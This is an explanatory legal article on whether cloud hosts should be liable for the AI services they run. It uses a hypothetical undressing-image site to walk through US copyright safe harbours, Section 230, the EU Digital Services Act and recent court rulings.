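# Intermediary liability and whether cloud hosts should answer for the AI services they run

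## How AI services depend on cloud hosts, and what it means for a host to answer for one

Intermediary liability law covers when a company is legally responsible for what other people do with its service. An intermediary carries, stores or processes what others supply. Internet access providers and web hosts are the standard examples. Legislatures in the United States and Europe wrote the main rules between 1996 and 2000, with web pages and copied music in mind. Courts and lawmakers now have to decide whether those rules, or different ones, should apply to cloud hosts, which rent other companies the computing power to train and run AI services.

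### From the chip to the end user

Marlpit, a hypothetical company, has five employees and one product, a website that restyles photographs. A user uploads a picture, types an instruction and gets a new picture a few seconds later. Most users want a tidier headshot, but some upload a photograph of a classmate and ask to see her without clothes. Marlpit's terms of use forbid this, but its filter is weak and nobody there has made time to improve it.

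Marlpit owns almost no hardware. It generates its pictures on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A firm such as Nvidia designs the chips, and a firm such as TSMC manufactures them. A data centre owner provides the building, power and cooling. A cloud host installs the chips there and rents them out by the hour. A reseller rents a block of that capacity and rents it out in smaller lots. Marlpit's contract is with the reseller, so the cloud host may never have heard of Marlpit. The image model comes from a developer that published it for anyone to download, so the developer has no contract with Marlpit either. Marlpit, the application company, adds the website, the payment page and the filter. A content delivery network, whose servers sit between a website and its visitors, passes the pages to the end user.

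In practice, one firm often does several of these jobs. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and give the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. They also record that ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's language models through a licence from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which in this case distributes another company's models as well as renting out machines.

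Marlpit has many real counterparts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites where a visitor could upload a photograph of a real person and get back a sexualised image. The sites drew more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Most advertised themselves as undressing tools, but articles recommending such tools also listed general photo editors made for other purposes. The tools typically run on a general-purpose open model such as Stable Diffusion or Flux.

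The companies that keep these sites online are only partly known. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Cloudflare, a content delivery network, served 104 of the 181 sites, and Vercel, which hosts the visible part of websites, served another 28. The Institute used domain registrations, security certificates and similar records, which show who delivers a site's pages but not whose GPUs generate its images. Lakatos, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, inspected the source code of 85 such sites and linked 62 of them to Amazon or Cloudflare, though that number combines hosting with delivery. Neither count shows that the infrastructure companies knew what their customers were doing, and the Institute states that it is not suggesting they did.

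### Why the host attracts attention

A person whose photograph ends up on such a site would ordinarily sue whoever made the image or whoever runs the site, but the operators are hard to reach. Privacy services hid the owners of 80% of the domains in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's sample. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in both England and Belize, and its terms specified Estonian law. A large cloud host, by contrast, has a known address and enough money to pay a judgment.

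A host can also restrict or end rented access to chips at any time, whereas a government cannot call back a chip once a company has exported it, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. There are also few large hosts to deal with. In the part of Cen and colleagues' map that covers computing and hardware, the best-connected tenth of 740 companies account for about 86% of the recorded relationships. The map counts relationships found in public documents, using a search that began from 36 model developers, so this figure measures prominence better than market share, but it is consistent with a market that has few large hosts.

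The trouble is that responsibility usually follows knowledge and control, and the chain scatters both. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, divide it into a developer, a deployer who adapts the model to a particular use, a user, and a recipient who experiences the result without having had any part in producing it. The developer knows the model's failure modes but not how people will use it. The deployer customises it for the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. The user knows the purpose and may know nothing of the weaknesses. Nobody sees the whole. These four roles leave no separate place for a company that merely rents out the machines, which is some measure of how unsettled its position is. (Microsoft, itself a large cloud host, helped to fund the research.)

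### Renting a machine and renting a model

A host's involvement in a service depends on what it rents out. The standard vocabulary comes from *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US government's standards institute. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer gets processing, storage and networking and can run any software on them, including its own operating system, while the host controls the underlying infrastructure. Marlpit rents in this way. It chooses and installs the model, writes the filter, and could delete the filter without telling anyone.

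In what Mell and Grance call software as a service, the customer uses the host's own application and controls little beyond a few settings. Their 2011 definition is much older than today's AI products, but it is the nearest match to a managed model service, in which the host runs an AI model and customers send it requests. If Marlpit had bought its pictures this way, the host's systems would have received every photograph and instruction, and the host's software would have produced every nude. In a middle category, platform as a service, customers put their own applications on an operating system that the host maintains. A host that runs a model after the customer has modified it falls close to this category, but the definition does not settle whether the arrangement is nearer to software as a service or to infrastructure as a service.

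Policy proposals can depend on this distinction without highlighting it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that "compute providers", as policy papers usually call cloud hosts, help enforce AI regulation. The proposal covers IaaS but not services that offer ready-made models, so a reader who takes "the cloud" to mean both would overestimate its reach.

Customers also rent machines for two jobs, training a model and running it. In training, a program works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the model's internal values until its outputs improve. Running the model, which engineers call inference, applies those values to a new request. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, at present in one place, while a small image site can run on a handful. The abuse of the classmate's photograph happens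 when Marlpit runs its model. The host on whose machines the developer trained that model, perhaps years before, has a much weaker connection to her. Egan and Heim's proposal concerns the development of very large models, not their later use, so it would not cover Marlpit.

With a technique called low-rank adaptation, a user can teach an existing image model to reproduce a particular person's face from a few photographs. Researchers cited by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found nearly 35,000 such models of real people available for public download. In such cases the training is itself part of the abuse, and it uses far too little computing for a host to spot it by usage alone.

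### Five meanings of "answer"

The claim that a cloud host should answer for Marlpit can mean at least five things. They differ in what someone has to prove and what the host then has to do, and a good argument for one may not support another.

The host might owe damages for a wrong of its own. The usual claim would be negligence, which requires a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure is not absolute and depends on foreseeability and the precautions taken. If the host ran the image model itself without a filter, the classmate could point to that specific omission. If it only rented out GPUs, she would first have to persuade a court that it owed her a duty of care. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*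 (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to manufacturers of defective components and software. Whether rented computing counts as a component of the AI product that runs on it is a separate question.

Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court described two kinds in copyright law. Contributory liability requires that the provider intended people to use its service for infringement, and knowing that customers infringe is not enough. A claimant can show that intent only if the provider encouraged infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Vicarious liability falls on a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Abusive images will often raise claims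 outside copyright, where other tests may apply. Marlpit's host is also two steps removed from the act, since the end user made the picture with Marlpit's tool and the host supplied services to Marlpit.

A court can also issue an order against the host without finding it at fault. Husovec (2017), in *Injunctions against intermediaries in the European Union*, describes European courts compelling intermediaries to block websites, filter content or disconnect users even when nobody alleged that the intermediary had done anything wrong. He calls such companies accountable but not liable. The orders are meant to prevent future harm, and they developed in intellectual property law. The EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that courts can issue them even against a host that meets every condition for protection from liability, as the Kluwer Copyright Blog explained in *YouTube and Cyando, injunctions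 against intermediaries and general monitoring obligations* (2021). Under that model, a court could order Marlpit's host to switch off the machines without awarding the classmate anything.

A host can also answer for a service by removing material after notice. Under American copyright law, a host that receives a proper complaint keeps a legal protection only if it "expeditiously" takes the material down or disables access to it, in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. If the host ignores the complaint, it loses that protection, but the copyright owner still has to show that the host was liable, a point on which the U.S. Supreme Court relied in *Cox*. A legislature could instead require removal outright and fine hosts that fail to do it.

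Lastly, a regulator may require the host to check, record or report. The host owes these duties to the state and is penalized for breaking one even if nobody can prove an injury. Heim and colleagues compare cloud hosts with airlines, which verify passengers' identities, and with banks, which keep records and act against illicit payments. Hosts already have some of these duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material. A duty to report might help the police find whoever abused the classmate's photograph, but it would not compensate her.

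### Protection from liability, and what a host knows

Two kinds of rule remove liability. An immunity bars a type of claim regardless of what the defendant did after learning of the harm. A safe harbour bars the claim only if the defendant meets certain conditions, such as prompt removal. The statutes that create these protections differ in whom they cover, and none of their drafters had GPU rental in mind. A duty of care, by contrast, is a reason for imposing liability. A host outside every safe harbour may therefore still owe nothing, if no rule made it liable in the first place.

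A host's protection from liability can depend partly on its purpose. Recital 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, makes protection depend on what the host does once it has actual knowledge or awareness of illegal content. The passage before it denies protection to a provider whose main purpose is to facilitate illegal activity, for instance one that advertises that it does so. Offering encryption, or a system that makes users impossible to identify, does not by itself count against a provider. Under the purpose test, a host that marketed GPUs to undressing sites would have difficulty claiming protection, but a host would not lose protection merely because it never asked Marlpit's name.

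More often the argument is about knowledge. A host has actual knowledge if it in fact knew, and constructive knowledge if the law treats it as knowing because a reasonable company in its position would have found out. The Congressional Research Service explains that American copyright law uses a version in between, called "red flag" knowledge, where the host is aware of facts or circumstances that make the infringement apparent. The host has to know those facts, but it counts as knowing even if it avoids drawing the conclusion.

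If the host's managers read in a newspaper that undressing sites rent GPUs, they learn something about the trade in general but nothing about Marlpit. If a support engineer fixing a fault on Marlpit's account sees a folder of requests to undress named schoolgirls, that is at least a red flag. If a stranger writes to say that Marlpit is producing abusive images but attaches no evidence, the host knows of an accusation, which may be false, and has to choose between investigating, cutting off a paying customer and doing nothing. A rule based on constructive knowledge would push the host to look before anyone complained. How much it could find depends heavily on whether it rents out machines or runs the model itself.

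### Four views and what divides them

Writers on the subject defend four main positions, which a legislature could combine:

- A host should answer only for harm it intended to assist, by encouraging it or by selling a service with no substantial lawful use.
- A host that helps to build or run an AI product should share liability for the harm that the product causes.
- A host should answer once someone has told it of a specific harm and it has failed to act.
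- A host should identify its customers and report large uses of computing to the government, whether or not any harm has occurred.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as who should bear the cost of an injury when whoever caused it cannot be found, but much of it is about three questions of fact. The first is whether complaints are usually right. Liability after notice is attractive if they are, and much less so if hosts respond to bad complaints by removing lawful material. The record of notice and takedown on the web provides evidence on this. The second is whether a host can see and control enough of what happens on its machines to prevent the harm, as shared liability assumes. The third is whether identity checks and cut-offs work. They are worthwhile only if they stop determined users, who may be able to borrow a name or move to another host.

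## What safe-harbour law protects, and whether it covers a host of AI services

If the classmate sued Marlpit's cloud host, the host's lawyers would look for a statute that protects it before arguing about what the host knew or could have prevented. American law has one statute for copyright and another, Section 230, for most other civil claims. The European Union has the Digital Services Act. All three cover material that other people supply, and a picture that a model makes on request does not clearly fit that description.

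### Copyright: protection in return for removal

Congress created the copyright safe harbour in 1998, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a service provider pays no damages or legal costs for a customer's infringement if the claim arises from one of four functions:

- transmitting material for someone else, by an automatic process, without changing it or choosing who receives it
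- caching, which means keeping temporary copies of other people's online material so that later visitors get it faster
- storing material at a user's direction
- linking to material elsewhere, for example through a directory or search engine

The Congressional Research Service describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain", in which internet companies get protection from liability in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners. A company that only transmits material has few obligations in return. One that stores material must register an agent to receive complaints, and must either have no actual or red-flag knowledge of the infringement or act expeditiously once it learns of it. It also loses protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. This last condition closely resembles the test for vicarious liability, although courts have required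 more control than the ability to delete a file.

Every provider, whatever its function, also needs to adopt a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell subscribers about it, and carry it out reasonably. The statute does not define a repeat infringer or set a threshold number of complaints. This is manageable when the subscriber is one person who regularly shares infringing files. But Marlpit is a single subscriber with many end users, and the statute does not settle whether infringements by a hundred of them make Marlpit a repeat infringer.

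Under notice and takedown, a photographer who finds one of her portraits on a stranger's website can send the host's agent a signed notice that identifies the work, says where the copy is, gives her contact details and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The host removes the copy and tells its subscriber. If the subscriber thinks she is mistaken, he can send a counter-notice that gives his name and address and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host forwards it to the photographer and restores the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving it, unless she tells the host that she has gone to court. A host that skips the restoration steps keeps its protection against the photographer, but the subscriber can sue it over the removal.

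The two sides take different risks. Under penalty of perjury, the photographer swears only that she may act for the copyright owner, while the subscriber swears that he believes the removal was a mistake. A complainant owes damages for knowingly misrepresenting an infringement but not for carelessness, which is one reason researchers have studied how many notices are wrong.

Providers do not have to monitor their systems to keep the safe harbour. Courts can still order a protected host to close a named account, and a copyright owner can subpoena the host for what it knows about an infringer's identity. A subpoena could be useful against a company that hides its owners, but the classmate would need to own the copyright in the picture. That copyright normally belongs to whoever took the photograph, so she could use the procedure if it was a selfie but probably not otherwise.

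### Section 230: protection with no duty to remove

For privacy, defamation, negligence and most other civil claims, the relevant statute is Section 230 of the Communications Act (*Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*), which Congress passed in 1996. To be protected, a defendant must show that it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and that another "information content provider" provided that information. An "interactive computer service" includes any service that gives multiple users access to a server.

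Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, and most of the argument about AI concerns this definition. One item can therefore have several providers. A company that helps to make an item cannot claim Section 230 protection for it, even if someone else did most of the work.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protects a service even if it leaves material up after a victim complains. Under that reading, a host that ignored the classmate's letters would have the same protection as one that replied within the hour. Section 230 also protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers objectionable, so a host that cut Marlpit off would have a defence if Marlpit sued.

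Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy statutes and, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking cases. States can enforce their own laws only where these are consistent with Section 230, a test that a statute such as California's AB 621, on services that keep supplying undressing sites, may have to meet. Courts disagree about the intellectual property exception. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, limits it to federal law. The Third Circuit, in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), included a state-law right to control commercial use of one's likeness. A woman whose face appeared in an undressing site's advertising might therefore have a claim against an intermediary in a Philadelphia court but not in a San Francisco one.

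In August 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection (Cope, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*). The panel treated the statute as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit, according to Techdirt's *section 230* archive. Both accounts come from critics of the decision, but it does make Section 230 less valuable in that circuit, because a host with a good argument under the statute may have to pay for years of litigation before an appeals court considers it.

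### The European Union: one set of exemptions for all illegal content

European legislators did not split the subject by type of claim. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 created exemptions for conduits, caches and hosts, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) took them over. According to LexisNexis' *EU Digital Services Act*, the new versions replaced the old on 17 February 2024. Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, stress the continuity with the earlier law, and the article numbers bear them out:

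| Rule | 2000 Directive | Digital Services Act | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Article 12 | Article 4 | No liability if the provider does not start the transmission, choose the receiver, or select or change the information |
| Caching | Article 13 | Article 5 | No liability for temporary copies that speed up or secure onward transmission, if the provider removes a copy once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal |
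| Hosting | Article 14 | Article 6 | No liability for stored information if the host does not know of the illegality, or acts expeditiously once it does |
| Voluntary checks | None | Article 7 | A provider does not lose its exemption solely by looking for illegal content diligently and in good faith |
| Monitoring | Article 15 | Article 8 | No general duty to monitor, or to look for signs of illegal activity |
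| Notices | None | Article 16 | Hosts must accept electronic reports of illegal content and decide on them |

The exemptions cover any kind of liability for any kind of illegal content, so the same test applies to the classmate's privacy claim and the photographer's copyright claim. As with other safe harbours, a host that does not qualify for an exemption is liable only if another rule of EU or national law makes it liable.

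Article 6 has two standards of knowledge. A host facing a claim for damages loses protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, much like red-flag knowledge in American copyright law. For other kinds of liability, such as criminal liability, only actual knowledge counts. A host is also not exempt when a customer acts under its authority or control. The legislators' example is a marketplace that sets its traders' prices.

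Under Article 16, a complainant gives reasons, the exact location of the material, a name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Reports of child sexual abuse can be anonymous. A notice gives the host actual knowledge if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host must then decide promptly and not arbitrarily, and tell the complainant the result. Article 17 requires it to give reasons to the customer whose material it restricts. Unlike American law, the regulation sets no timetable for putting material back.

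Courts can make orders against a host without finding it at fault, but the ban on general monitoring limits those orders. A court could not, for example, tell Marlpit's host to search every customer's machines for undressing software.

### Neutral and active hosts

The exemptions assume a neutral provider, so a host can meet every condition in Article 6 and still be unprotected. The European Parliament and Council describe neutrality as merely technical and automatic processing of the information the customer supplies. A provider is active, and therefore not exempt, if its role gives it knowledge of that information or control over it.

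The test of whether a host is active comes from the EU's Court of Justice. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company sued over unauthorised sales of its products on eBay. The Court held that eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service, take a fee and give customers general information without becoming active, but that it became active if it optimised how particular offers looked or promoted them. Even a neutral marketplace lost its exemption from liability if it was aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" would have recognised the illegality.

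*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) concerned music on YouTube and files on a storage service called Uploaded. The Court held that a platform does not become active merely by indexing uploads automatically, offering a search box, recommending videos to match a user's profile or using software to detect infringing copies. It also held that a platform does not lose safe-harbour protection merely because it is generally aware that people misuse its service.

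A marketplace can lose its exemption by promoting an offer, but a video platform does not lose its exemption by recommending a video. These results are easier to reconcile if the deciding factor is whether the company works on a particular customer's material or runs one automatic process on everybody's. The Court may have moved the line again in June 2026 with its ruling in *WebGroup*, a case about age checks on pornographic sites. A columnist in Techdirt's *intermediary liability* archive reads the judgment as suggesting that sites should answer for what their algorithms recommend. He has long opposed that idea and is describing what he fears, so his reading needs some caution. The eBay test matters more for cloud hosts, since a company that rents out GPUs recommends nothing. Under that test, a host whose engineer helps one customer tune its model starts to resemble a marketplace that improves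 one seller's offers.

### Russmedia and personal data

In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the hosting exemption does not cover one large class of duties. The facts set out in the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) are close to the classmate's case. In 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement offering a woman's sexual services on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia. It included her telephone number and photographs of her used without her consent. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A second reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host.

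The Court of Justice held that Russmedia could not rely on the exemption, because the claim rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Removing the advertisement within an hour therefore did not protect the company, although that would satisfy almost any reading of "expeditiously". Russmedia was a "controller", a company that decides why and how to process personal data. Before publishing, it had to identify advertisements that contained sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If the advertiser was someone else, Russmedia had to refuse the advertisement unless the person described had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It also had to take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements.

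Lawyers disagree about how new the Russmedia judgment is. WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) calls it a departure from long-standing case law on hosts. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principle, only a broad idea of who is a controller and a strict separation between data protection and intermediary liability. Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, records doubts about how far the judgment extends beyond its facts. The text of the Digital Services Act supports Greenberg Traurig on the separation, since it leaves data protection law untouched. But WSGR Data Advisor is more convincing on the practical result, because a marketplace cannot identify sensitive advertisements before publication without examining all of them, which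 is hard to distinguish from the general monitoring that Article 8 of the Act rules out.

Marlpit decides what happens to the photographs it receives, so it is probably a controller. But *Russmedia* is about publishing to the world, and a court would have to extend it to cover a site that returns a picture to one person. If a court did so, Marlpit would have to check that the person in each photograph had uploaded it or agreed to its use. The cloud host is in a better position, because the duties in *Russmedia* fall on controllers, and a company that handles data only on a customer's instructions is a "processor" under the GDPR. A host that reserved the right to reuse customers' pictures, for instance to train its own model, would considerably weaken its claim to be a processor.

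### Canada, Brazil and India

Canada's copyright law uses a system known as notice-and-notice, which has no takedown step. Since 2015, an intermediary that receives a complaint has had to forward it to the customer and keep records identifying the customer for six months, or a year if the copyright owner sues. An intermediary that fails to do so owes the owner between C$5,000 and C$10,000. A mistaken complaint does little damage because the material stays up, but it also stays up when the complaint is justified.

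Brazil has widened platforms' liability for users' content. Under its 2014 internet law, a platform was generally liable only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the content, with an exception for intimate images. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that rule partly unconstitutional. Until Congress passes a new one, a platform can be liable for most illegal content if it fails to remove it after a private notice, although defamation still requires a court order. The court presumes platforms liable for illegal content in paid advertisements or spread by networks of automated accounts. For the gravest material, including child sexual abuse and incitement to terrorism, a platform is liable for a systemic failure to prevent it.

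In India an intermediary keeps its protection if it follows government rules on due diligence, which have become much stricter. Amendments in force since 20 February 2026 cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three, and the time for acting on a complaint about intimate images from 24 hours to two. They also require an intermediary whose tools generate synthetic pictures, sound or video to label the output and take technical measures against unlawful uses. A company like Marlpit could therefore count as an intermediary with extra duties under India's rules, whereas courts in the United States and Germany have begun to treat such companies as authors.

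### Who provides what a model generates

One judge issued the clearest American rulings on 24 March 2026, in two cases described in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026). Both cases involved fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that the swindlers had used Meta's advertising tool, which generates additional text and images to accompany an advertiser's message. The judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that although the tool would not have produced the false statements without prompting from the swindlers, the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta".

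In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. The same judge dismissed that case because the scammers alone had written the lies and Meta's tools for distributing them were neutral as to content. Together, the rulings put the boundary where the company's software starts to write content. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* may leave Section 230 covering output that repeats what a user or a source provided, but not what the model adds.

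AI companies can counter that a model's output might count as other people's information, rearranged, because the model learns from text and pictures that other people made. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that this argument should fail where the false statement existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it, and that people also write by rearranging words they have met. In a 2025 ruling collected in Goldman (2026), *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, the court similarly held that LiveRamp, whose marketplace sold files on individuals, was a content provider of those files because it was at least partly responsible for creating them.

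The law firm Crowell & Moring argues for protection in *The Pipe Not the Posts*. It relies on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court described recommendation algorithms as passive and indifferent to content. But the case is weak support for protecting AI that composes its own text, because the Court decided it under the law on aiding and abetting terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm was passing along posts that users had already written. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it should not protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Brown in *DOES SECTION 230 PROTECT AI*.

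*Bouck* has limits as a precedent. The judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact, as the lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out. In June he dismissed the case on another ground. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by alleging that Meta helped to write the false statements, but he reasoned that this made the case a suit about a defendant's lies in the sale of securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. A second judge followed him in July.

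Several courts have ruled on AI output without settling whether Section 230 protects it, partly because defendants do not always invoke the law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued over ChatGPT's invented claim that he was linked to embezzlement. OpenAI did not raise Section 230 and won on ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests a reason. A company that asks a court to decide what AI output is may get an answer that removes its free-speech protection as well. In January 2026, Swift's *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (2026) described the question of whether an AI company is a creator or a host as open. Women are now suing Grok's developer, xAI, over sexual deepfakes of themselves. A judge let that case continue in September, but the decision reported in Law360's *Grok-Maker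 Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* concerned only timing and venue. Congress has not resolved the question either. Fortune (2025) reports that an objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill to deny AI companies immunity for what their systems generate. Still, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage.

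In Germany, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, according to Techdirt's *liability* archive. The summaries had falsely connected two publishers with scams by confusing them with other companies. The court classified Google as a direct infringer because the summary was Google's own content and not a list of other people's pages. This agrees with the Digital Services Act, whose exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself, but it is an interim decision of a regional court. The European Commission opened proceedings against X over Grok in January 2026, but they concern a very large platform's duty to assess and reduce risks, which applies whether or not X is exempt from liability.

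### Whether Marlpit's host keeps protection that Marlpit lacks

Marlpit's end user supplied the photograph and the instruction, but the model supplied the naked body, which is the harmful part. If a court followed *Bouck*, it would find Marlpit at least partly responsible for creating the picture, and Marlpit could not use Section 230. Marlpit would reply that the end user asked for exactly this and that its tool serves everyone alike, but the swindlers in *Bouck* had also asked for what they got. Proving that the end user was also a content provider would not help Marlpit, because the statute allows for more than one.

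The cloud host that only rented out machines has a stronger claim to protection. It chose neither the model nor the filter, and both Marlpit and the end user count as "another" content provider in relation to it. A web host's processors assemble every page they serve, yet nobody considers the web host an author. This is a problem for the classmate, who could argue that the cloud host was partly responsible for the picture because its chips performed every calculation that produced it. Reason treats it as obvious that a neo-Nazi group, and not its hosting service, answers for threats on the group's site. A September 2026 ruling on Google's app store is a closer comparison. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge held that Section 230 barred claims over fraudulent apps made by others, but allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint.

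That result could change if the host is involved with its customer's product. EZ Lynk runs what Goldman describes as a type of app store for software that modifies vehicles. In August 2025 a federal appeals court let the US government's case against the company proceed because the government had plausibly alleged that EZ Lynk helped develop software for defeating emissions controls. A cloud host whose engineers adapted Marlpit's model to undress people in images would face the same argument.

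The host is also vulnerable because Section 230 applies only to claims that treat the defendant as a publisher, whoever made the picture. The classmate might argue that the host carelessly rented GPUs to a company it knew to be dangerous, which is a complaint about supplying equipment. Plaintiffs have already had some success with claims about conduct other than publishing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a court held that a chatbot's makers plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of its design were foreseeable, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The host would answer that the classmate's injury still comes from the content of a picture, the reasoning that defeated the plaintiffs in *Suddeth*. The rulings of 2025 and 2026 involve platforms, app stores and AI developers, and they leave open whether Section 230 blocks such a claim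 against a company that rents out computing power.

With a managed model service, the positions partly reverse. The host's own model generates the nude, so *Bouck* applies to the host directly. Marlpit only passes on requests and results, so it could now point to the host as the other content provider, though its choice of settings and standing instructions might make it a co-creator. A company can also be both host and content provider. X, for example, stores users' posts and answers questions about them through Grok. Villanueva (2026) uses this combination in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* to show how the statute becomes less straightforward.

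For copyright claims, section 512 defines service providers to include operators of facilities for online services, which should include a cloud host. Marlpit's model files and saved pictures are material the host stores at a user's direction. But the infringement has to occur "by reason of the storage". American courts have read those words broadly to cover automatic steps that make an upload viewable, such as converting a video to another format. Generating a new picture goes well beyond that, and none of the four functions describes it. This gap is less serious for a host of raw machines, because a copyright owner would still have to meet the tests for secondary liability in *Cox*.

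The wording of the EU's Digital Services Act is more favourable to the host. The Act lists cloud computing as an example of hosting. It adds that providing the infrastructure beneath someone else's website does not in itself disseminate that site's content to the public, so the host avoids the extra duties of online platforms. A picture that Marlpit's software makes and saves is information provided by Marlpit, the host's customer. The host can therefore be exempt from liability for the picture even if Marlpit is liable for it as its own content. The host can lose this exemption if it receives an adequate notice and fails to act.

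Two doubts remain about how the law applies to a host of AI services. The first is whether the exemption covers computing, since Article 6 protects a host from liability for information it stores. If Marlpit generates the nude, sends it to the end user and deletes it seconds later, the classmate's complaint is about the computing, and the exemption may not apply. Legislators counted cloud computing as hosting, so they presumably meant to protect more than storage, but the article mentions only storage. The second doubt is what the host should do with a notice. As a general rule, the Act directs complaints to the company with the technical and operational ability to act against the specific item, so that lawful material stays up. Marlpit can delete one picture, but a host that supplies only raw machines may be able to act only by switching off Marlpit's machines, which would also stop its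 headshot service.

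## The view that a host should answer only for harm it intended to assist

The narrowest rule that could make an unprotected host liable requires intent. Under this rule, the classmate would have to prove that Marlpit's cloud host meant to help people make abusive pictures, not just that it knew about the pictures and kept renting out the chips. The Supreme Court has adopted this rule for copyright claims and a closely related one for terrorism claims.

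### The case for requiring intent

Companies and campaign groups made much of this argument in 2025 briefs to the Supreme Court in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record labels had sued Cox, an internet access provider, over music its subscribers pirated. Google (2025), in a brief with Amazon, Microsoft and others, argued that a claimant should have to prove "conscious, culpable conduct" by the intermediary, and that merely failing to act does not qualify. All three are large cloud hosts with an obvious interest in the outcome. Analog's *Observations on Cox v. Sony* (2026), a copyright teacher's notes on the case, gives a reason to be wary when any company claims to defend the public interest here. Sony won the 1984 ruling that protects makers of general-purpose copying equipment, but in *Cox* it argued for a narrower version of that protection.

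The companies' interest does not make them wrong. A rented GPU can be used to restyle a headshot, forecast the weather or make a fake nude image of a schoolgirl, and the host signs the same contract for all three. In its *Brief of Computer & Communications Industry Association as Amicus Curiae* (2025), the trade association CCIA points out that practically every internet business knows that some customers will misuse its service. If knowledge plus continued service created liability, a provider could safely serve only vetted customers who could promise to cover its losses if someone sued. A large bank could make that promise, but neither Marlpit, with five employees, nor an honest start-up of the same size could.

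CCIA also rejects a compromise under which a provider is liable only if it fails to take "simple measures" against infringement it knows about. A claimant can describe almost anything the provider left undone as simple. The association wants a rule clear enough for a judge to dismiss a weak case early, because a long lawsuit can ruin a provider even if it wins. Its example is Veoh, a video site that went bankrupt despite defeating a copyright suit.

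A second argument is that intermediaries cannot judge the disputes brought to them. The ACLU and Center for Democracy and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2025), written with help from several copyright scholars, describes the notices Cox received as untested allegations about transmissions that had already finished, which left Cox nothing to inspect. This argument is less persuasive for a web host, which has the file, and the two groups themselves distinguish companies that store files from those that only transmit them. A GPU host is somewhere in between, because it may be storing Marlpit's model but a picture can disappear from its machines within seconds. Even if the host saw the picture, it could not tell from it whether the woman had consented.

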